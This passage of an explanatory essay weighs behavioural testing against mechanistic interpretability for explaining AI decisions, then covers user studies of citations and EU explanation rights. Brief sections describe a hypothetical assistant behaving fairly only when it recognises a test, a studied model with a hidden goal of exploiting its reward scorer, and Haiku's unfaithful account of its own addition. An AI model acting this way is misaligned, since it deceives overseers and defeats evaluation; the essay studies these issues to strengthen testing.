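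The results also differ because the tests use different kinds of cases. Hint tests concentrate on cues that a model shouldn't follow, and count only the answers that followed them. The records that Mayne and colleagues used contain mostly ordinary, relevant facts, which a model has no obvious reason to conceal. Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become uninformative as models stop following hints, but all eleven models that Dhoot and colleagues tested later in 2026 still followed simple ones.

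Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked models' explanations with two published measures of faithfulness and found that the measures can disagree substantially. Anyone who claims that a model's explanations are faithful therefore needs to specify the test.

The assistant's explanation is a good source of hypotheses for the staff. If the explanation is that the box was opened, they can resubmit the request with an unopened box. But they can't rely on it to rule anything out, so if they suspect that running a business counted against the customer, they still have to change that detail and run the request again.

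## What behavioural evidence can and cannot say about mechanism

Rerunning requests can show the staff that mentioning a business makes a refund less likely, but not what the assistant computes from that mention. For many purposes they don't need to know. They can test a commercial model without seeing its weights, and the test measures the decision that the customer complained about. They can also check their explanation on similar requests, where deleting the mention of a business should make a refund more likely. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or too broad.

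Behavioural tests cannot fully replace a mechanistic explanation, because the staff can test only a finite number of requests. Different computations can produce the same decisions on all of those requests and different decisions on the next one. If the staff could predict every decision, a description of the network's internals would add little that they could use.

### Two refund rules that pass the same tests

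Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds on orders of up to £180 in total. The assistant might follow the policy by adding up the prices of all the items (rule A), or it might compare only the price of the most expensive item with £180 (rule B).

| Order | Rule A: total price | Rule B: highest price |
|---|---|---|
| One item at £20 | Refund | Refund |
| One item at £179 | Refund | Refund |
| One item at £181 | Refusal | Refusal |
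| One item at £250 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Two items at £100 each | Refusal | Refund |

If the staff test only orders with one item, they can find the limit to within a pound or two and still not know which rule the assistant follows. Bayes' theorem makes this precise:

odds of A against B after a test = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

For an order with one item, both rules predict the same result, so the fraction is 1 and even a thousand such tests leave the odds unchanged. For an order with two items at £100, the rules predict different results, so a single test can distinguish them. The staff can run this test without looking inside the model, but only if someone thinks to try such an order.

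Testing a random sample of real orders helps only if the rules disagree fairly often. A sample of 100 will contain no orders on which they disagree about 13% of the time if the disagreement rate is 2%, and about 90% of the time if it is 0.1%.

Different computations can produce the same output for every possible input. A third rule might start with £180, subtract each price in turn, and refuse if the result falls below zero. It makes the same decision as rule A on every order, so no comparison of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. The difference doesn't matter to a customer, but it does matter to a developer who wants to edit the part of the network that stores the total.

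Arithmetic provides a real example of a rule that works on common inputs and fails on others. A model usually writes a sum from left to right, so it has to anticipate carries from digits it hasn't written yet. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that the pretrained models it investigated look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, which suggests that nothing will carry into the hundreds. A model that looks no further starts its answer with 3, but the units carry 1 into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds, so the correct answer is 402.

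With random digits, the tens add up to exactly 9 and receive a carry from the units in 4.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.45). A model that always got the hundreds digit wrong in these cases would still get it right in 95.5% of sums of two numbers. With more numbers to add, these chains of carries become more frequent and the shortcut works much less well.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Even a correct answer with a sensible explanation may not show how a model got the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, then "carried the 1" and added the tens.

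The Anthropic researchers traced the computation and found parallel paths instead. One path used a memorised table of one-digit sums to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Other paths estimated the sum at around 92. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. So the model's account was roughly right about adding 6 and 9, but wrong about carrying. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the answer in the conversation that contained the explanation.

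A single artificial neuron often has many unrelated roles, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a replacement model made of units called features, which are easier to interpret. One feature, for example, is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. For a given prompt, a program calculates how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The researchers remove the weakest connections and then group related features by hand, which gives them a hypothesis about the steps the original model used to reach its answer.

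They then tested the hypothesis by changing the features' values in the original model. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if the last digits being added were 9 and 9, while its estimate of the sum's size stayed mostly intact. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiment therefore supports the hypothesis of separate paths but doesn't confirm every detail.

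The outputs would have shown only that the model adds correctly and describes a method that works. The method it describes and the one it uses both give the right answer to any two-digit sum if they run without error. A simulatability test couldn't have exposed the false explanation either, because an observer can predict correct sums with or without it. Mistakes might have helped distinguish the two methods, since a forgotten carry would give 85, while an estimate that was too high could give 105. But a model that is good at such sums makes few mistakes.

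### How complete the tracing was

The account of addition is only partial. Lindsey and colleagues found the tracing informative for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. The replacement model for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest replacement model picked the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though these excluded the easiest predictions. When studying a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's output match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms.

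The tracing also treated the attention patterns as given. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it linked the answer "B" to features for that option, but it didn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. A later post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where these studies appeared, extends the method to attention and reports that this confirmed some hypotheses the researchers couldn't validate earlier.

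Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could imitate each layer's output perfectly and still use a different mechanism from the original. This is the same problem as with the two refund rules, but for individual layers. To check, they made the same change in the original model and the imitation and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they differed considerably more after further layers.

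Researchers can also describe similar computations in different terms. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and propose that the models add by rotating it like the hands of a clock. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found mostly show precise and rough versions of that method, although some, such as a feature for sums that start with 95, don't fit it. The studies examined different models, so both accounts may be right.

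### The case for looking inside

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that people need internal knowledge to anticipate how a model will behave in new contexts. Complex models have far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. Some methods explain single decisions, for instance by finding an edit that would flip the result, but these reveal only narrow aspects of a system. Kästner and Crook don't think that collecting many such explanations would reveal the whole. They want to find the system's functional organisation, meaning which parts matter, what each one does and how they work together.

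Kästner and Crook illustrate the need to look inside a model with CLIP, which matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook argue that researchers could not have predicted this from ordinary reliability testing. Highlighting the label as the decisive part of the image doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

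This example shows that internal findings can suggest good tests, but not that only internal findings generalise. Once someone suspects that written labels affect the model's output, a photograph of a labelled apple exposes the weakness, and tests with other objects and labels show how far it extends. Even with the internal finding, someone would have to run those tests to learn how often the error occurs.

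The addition research gives Kästner and Crook better support. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in academic citations. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model seemed to calculate the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Someone testing arithmetic would probably not have thought of citations, and a correct year wouldn't have shown whether the model had calculated or remembered it.

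Knowing one mechanism helps with a new case only if the model uses that mechanism there. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms in parallel on almost every prompt. When Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another went straight from Dallas to Austin. Finding the path through Texas doesn't show which path will dominate for a less familiar city.

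Scale is a further difficulty, though Kästner and Crook argue that researchers don't need to examine every parameter, because patterns recur. In their main example, the image classifier InceptionV1, a circuit that detects curves has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does. One of the researchers who studied this circuit set the weights of a similar one by hand, and the two circuits responded to images in much the same way. In language, the closest equivalents are accounts of very small models. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) explains in detail how a one-layer model trained only on addition works, and identifies a rare case that the model handled badly. Nobody has a comparable account of a large commercial model.

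Kästner and Crook accept that this work takes considerable resources and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They also think it complements methods that explain single outputs. This view is easier to defend than their claim that only functional organisation supports prediction.

### The case for severe behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal findings are too fragile to settle questions about trust and control unless researchers combine them with tests of behaviour in varied contexts. Despite the broad title, their criticism concerns attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models, not all tracing of computations.

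A truth probe is a small classifier trained to separate true sentences from false ones using a model's internal activations. Its success suggests that the model represents truth. But one such probe, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones, so it had not found a general representation of truth. Later researchers overcame much of this problem, in one case by using two directions in the activations instead of one. Even a probe that handles negation could be tracking what experts widely believe rather than what is true, since the two would agree on nearly all the training sentences.

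Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. An order with one item is not a severe test of whether the assistant adds up prices, because an assistant that looks only at the highest price would also pass. An order with two items at £100 is a severe test against that alternative. But the staff can design severe tests only against alternatives they have thought of. Friedman and Duede also concede that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they accept that their caution will slow progress. Kästner and Crook want knowledge of a model's internals because it might carry over to other contexts.

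A study of calendar questions shows both the uses and the limits of behavioural evidence. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 to 8, the number for August. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, so the model might instead have moved round that circle. To test this, the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from a calendar question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model often answered 14, which it should not have done if it had been moving round a circle of months. More than 60% of these transfers gave the expected sum, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and none produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both correspond to September.

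Both methods give February, so the right answer doesn't show which one the model used. Most of its wrong answers on shorter intervals came from questions that ran past December, which hints at a separate step for converting the sum into a month. The transfers gave much stronger evidence of this step. When the model answered a calendar question incorrectly, as it did for 20 months after October, the transfers still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the result, which the wrong month alone could not have shown.

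The study also bears out Friedman and Duede's warning, because the circle of months was real but suggested the wrong mechanism. Jin and Harrasse note more generally in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. However, to steer the answers by changing the model's number representations directly, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify them tenfold. For this reason, Goodfire's summary of the research, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the new account "compelling, but incomplete."

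Internal methods depend on behaviour for their best evidence. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's outputs as the most important check, because they are easy to interpret and because some of the agreement inside the network follows automatically from how the experiment works. In the Dallas example, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This was a fairly severe test, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect that answer. Mechanistic experiments like this one rely on changed outputs, as behavioural experiments do, but they alter the model's computation instead of the text it is given.

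### When a model recognises the test

Behavioural tests are also weaker evidence if a model acts differently when it detects a test. Suppose the assistant applied the refund policy fairly to any request that looked like a test but refused businesses the rest of the time. It would pass every test it recognised, and a run with no failures would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests that look like tests.

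Current models can often recognise a behavioural test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models about nearly identical applications, the models identified them as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, though this doesn't show that recognising the test changed a decision.

The staff can look for such a change by submitting the same request with and without signs of a test, using a neutral edit of similar length as a control. They can also reuse real requests from past customers. These measures reduce the problem but can't rule out a cue that nobody has thought of.

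Evidence from inside the model could show what behavioural tests miss. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Features related to those flaws were active in every conversation with a user, even when the topic was unrelated. Ordinary answers might never have revealed this. But the researchers warn that finding nothing suspicious would be only weak evidence of safety, because their method could easily miss the relevant computation.

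### Which questions need internal evidence

The staff can rerun the model to find out whether mentioning a business changed a decision, or how often the assistant breaks the refund policy on ordinary requests. They don't need internal evidence, because these questions are about inputs and outputs, and tests answer them more directly than tracing could. Tests can also rule out a proposed mechanism. For example, if the assistant consistently refunds two items at £100 each, it isn't applying a £180 limit to the total.

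When behavioural tests leave more than one possible mechanism, internal evidence is needed to determine which one produced an answer. For example, it is needed to determine whether Haiku carried a 1, or whether Llama got a month wrong while adding or while converting the sum. The model's own explanation isn't enough, because a model can describe a method that gives the right answer without having used it.

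Behavioural evidence is sometimes enough to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, but repeating familiar tests is not. People without access to the weights can list rules that fit the results so far, then test cases where those rules predict different outputs. A developer can also trace the model's internal computation to find rules that nobody had listed, then check their predictions against the model's outputs. This extra work makes most sense when a rare failure would do serious harm and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

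## What readers and people affected by decisions gain

Most people who read an assistant's answer never rerun the model or trace its computation. The shop's customer sees "two years" with a link beside it and decides whether to believe the answer. An explanation helps her judge it if it makes her more likely to accept right answers or reject wrong ones. Many experiments instead measure how much people trust an answer, and trust can rise whether or not the answer is right.

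### Links and trust

In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults nine answers written by Google's AI search feature (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). The questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. One group of 814 saw only the text, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links to its sources. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the bias scale reversed.

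Links raised the score by 0.091 points, which is small compared with the typical variation in scores of more than a point. The evidence is also weaker than the main analysis suggests, because that analysis treats each person's nine scores as independent. It gives a probability below 0.1% that chance would produce such a difference, but when Li and Aral reshuffled people among the groups at random, a difference this large appeared in 3% of the reshuffles.

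Li and Aral also tested whether links had to work and be relevant to raise trust, by replacing one link in some of the answers. In five answers the new link was broken, and in two it led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.021 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that links increase trust even when they are incorrect or hallucinated. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because only one link in an answer was bad and a reader who didn't click was unlikely to notice. For irrelevant pages, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.14 points to a rise of 0.12, so the bad link may have reduced trust by more than adding links had raised it.

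More worryingly, links significantly increased trust in an answer that contained an unintended error. Google's answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and one of the articles it cited was about deflation. Readers could have caught the mistake by reading that article.

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, also measured perceptions, in an experiment where 5,151 participants read a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with sources and others with a statement of the model's confidence. Both had small effects on how participants saw the chatbot, which disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

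### Do readers judge answers better?

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people reached the right answer. They gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Fewer than half of pilot participants had answered any given question correctly. For every question, participants saw an answer from a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both, or neither.

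| What came with the model's answer | Participants correct when the model was right | Participants correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Supporting paragraph | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The paragraph made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them reject more of the wrong answers but no more of the right ones. Even so, people who saw only links accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, more than the half they would have accepted by guessing at random.

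The best presentation depends on how often the model is right. If it is right with probability a, the share of correct final answers is

links only: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)

links and paragraph: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)

The two are equal when a is about 0.57. For a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be correct 69% of the time with links alone and 74% with both. Adding the paragraph would raise people's overall accuracy but make them worse at catching the model's errors. This calculation assumes people would treat a more accurate model the same way, which Kim and colleagues didn't test.

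Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, so they could learn little from the links. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a link were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Some of this difference may arise because careful people are more likely to click. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people used references most in ChatGPT, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Kim and colleagues supplied links that were real and relevant. Readers of deployed systems may gain less from clicking, since audits have found that many citations don't support the text.

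Readers also miss errors that they could catch from the text alone. Three of the 12 paragraphs written for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the figures it gave were 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Participants gave the correct answer 30.3% of the time when the paragraph contradicted itself, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent.

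A better layout might help readers check answers. *HoT* (2025) tests answers in which the model highlights the facts it takes from the question. Over 240 cases, people took nearly 25% less time to decide whether an answer was right, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that it was. Faster checking doesn't benefit readers if it comes from accepting more errors. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports more encouraging results from putting the most useful evidence first, so that readers can stop once they have seen enough. In a controlled study, people read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately.

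Readers may also mistake a source's support for an answer for an account of how the model produced it. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine thought its responses included a somewhat faithful explanation of how it had reached the answer. For one participant, a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". This participant was assuming citation faithfulness, which a link can't establish. The mistake matters to people whom an automated system has turned down, because EU law can entitle them to know how the decision was made.

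### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court in Vienna asked what this means, and the Court of Justice of the EU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the person affected can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand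 which of their personal data the company used, so that they can contest the result. The company has to explain even a complex system, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible.

The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible story about how a credit agency might have scored her is not enough. If the assessment that led to the refusal differed from the score she received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

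The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation. But the Court left the decision to the Vienna court and didn't approve counterfactuals for every automated decision. It is also unclear whether one counterfactual would describe the "principles" applied. If CK learned that a different address would have changed the result, she would know what to dispute, but not how her age or sex had counted.

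She would also have trouble checking the explanation. An expert appointed in Vienna had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores that the same rule had produced over about a year, but the Court didn't require such a list. If a company believes that the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in cases involving trade secrets, and the Court ruled that such a blanket exclusion conflicts with the GDPR.

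### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right doesn't cover a decision that an employee genuinely makes herself, using a model's assessment as one consideration. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies even if a decision isn't fully automated, provided an organisation bases it on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services such as credit. Article 86 excludes the Annex's entry for critical infrastructure, and the list doesn't cover a shop's ordinary refunds.

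A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. She can do this only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The date when the right begins is less clear. *Article 86*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the original date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the 2026 amendments moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. However, the proposal behind those amendments, reproduced in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), postponed only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final law has the same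 scope, Article 86 may formally have applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification are in one of the postponed sections. A person affected by a decision can therefore count on the right only from 2 December 2027.

### A loan refused with a language model's help

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a language model to read loan applications. The model receives an applicant's form, her bank statements and the bank's lending policy, and recommends refusal because her debt payments are too high. If the bank sends the refusal automatically, the GDPR standard applies. If a loan officer decides on the basis of the recommendation, Article 86 applies once it takes effect.

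A citation would point the applicant to the line in her bank statement and the clause in the policy. She could then see that the model had read an annual payment of €900 as monthly, and contest the refusal on that ground. The citation helps explain the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't show that the clause led to the recommendation.

Prompt attribution would help show an applicant which of her personal data affected the model's recommendation to the bank. Removing her debt payments from the prompt might make approval more likely, and so might removing a note about her maternity leave, which the model hadn't cited. A low score for a document wouldn't entitle the bank to tell her that it hadn't used that document. Her debts may appear in both the form and the statements, so removing only one of them might change little.

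A counterfactual test comes closest to the Court's remark. The bank could change the debt payments wherever they appear and run each version 100 times, with invented results like these:

| Monthly debt payments | Recommendations to refuse |
|---|---|
| €900 (her application) | 97 of 100 |
| €700 | 58 of 100 |
| €500 | 4 of 100 |

The bank could tell her that payments of €500 would almost certainly have led to a different recommendation. It would find it harder to answer an applicant with payments of €700. The model could recommend refusing her and then recommend approving an identical application, whereas a fixed scoring formula would give both the same result. To explain the outcome honestly, the bank would have to tell her that it was partly due to chance, and she could reasonably object.

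These tests explain the recommendation but not how the loan officer used it. To describe the system's role, as Article 86 requires, the bank needs to know whether officers read the recommendation before forming their own view and how often they depart from it. It could also give officers the same files with opposite recommendations and compare their decisions. An officer's signature is weak evidence of independent judgement, because participants in Kim and colleagues' study adopted between 68% and 83% of wrong answers. Those participants did, however, have less knowledge and less at stake than loan officers.

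The bank also chooses which counterfactual to report. Its letter could truthfully tell the applicant about her debts and leave out her maternity leave, and she can't run the model herself to find out. A supervisory authority could have the tests repeated, but only if the bank had kept the full prompt, the settings and access to the same version of the model. Even after complete tests, someone would have to compare the factors they revealed with the law to decide whether the bank may count maternity leave against her.

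A fluent letter might also discourage a refused loan applicant from objecting, just as the supporting paragraphs led paid participants to accept more wrong answers to trivia questions. The applicant has more reason to check than they did, but she can check only what the bank discloses.
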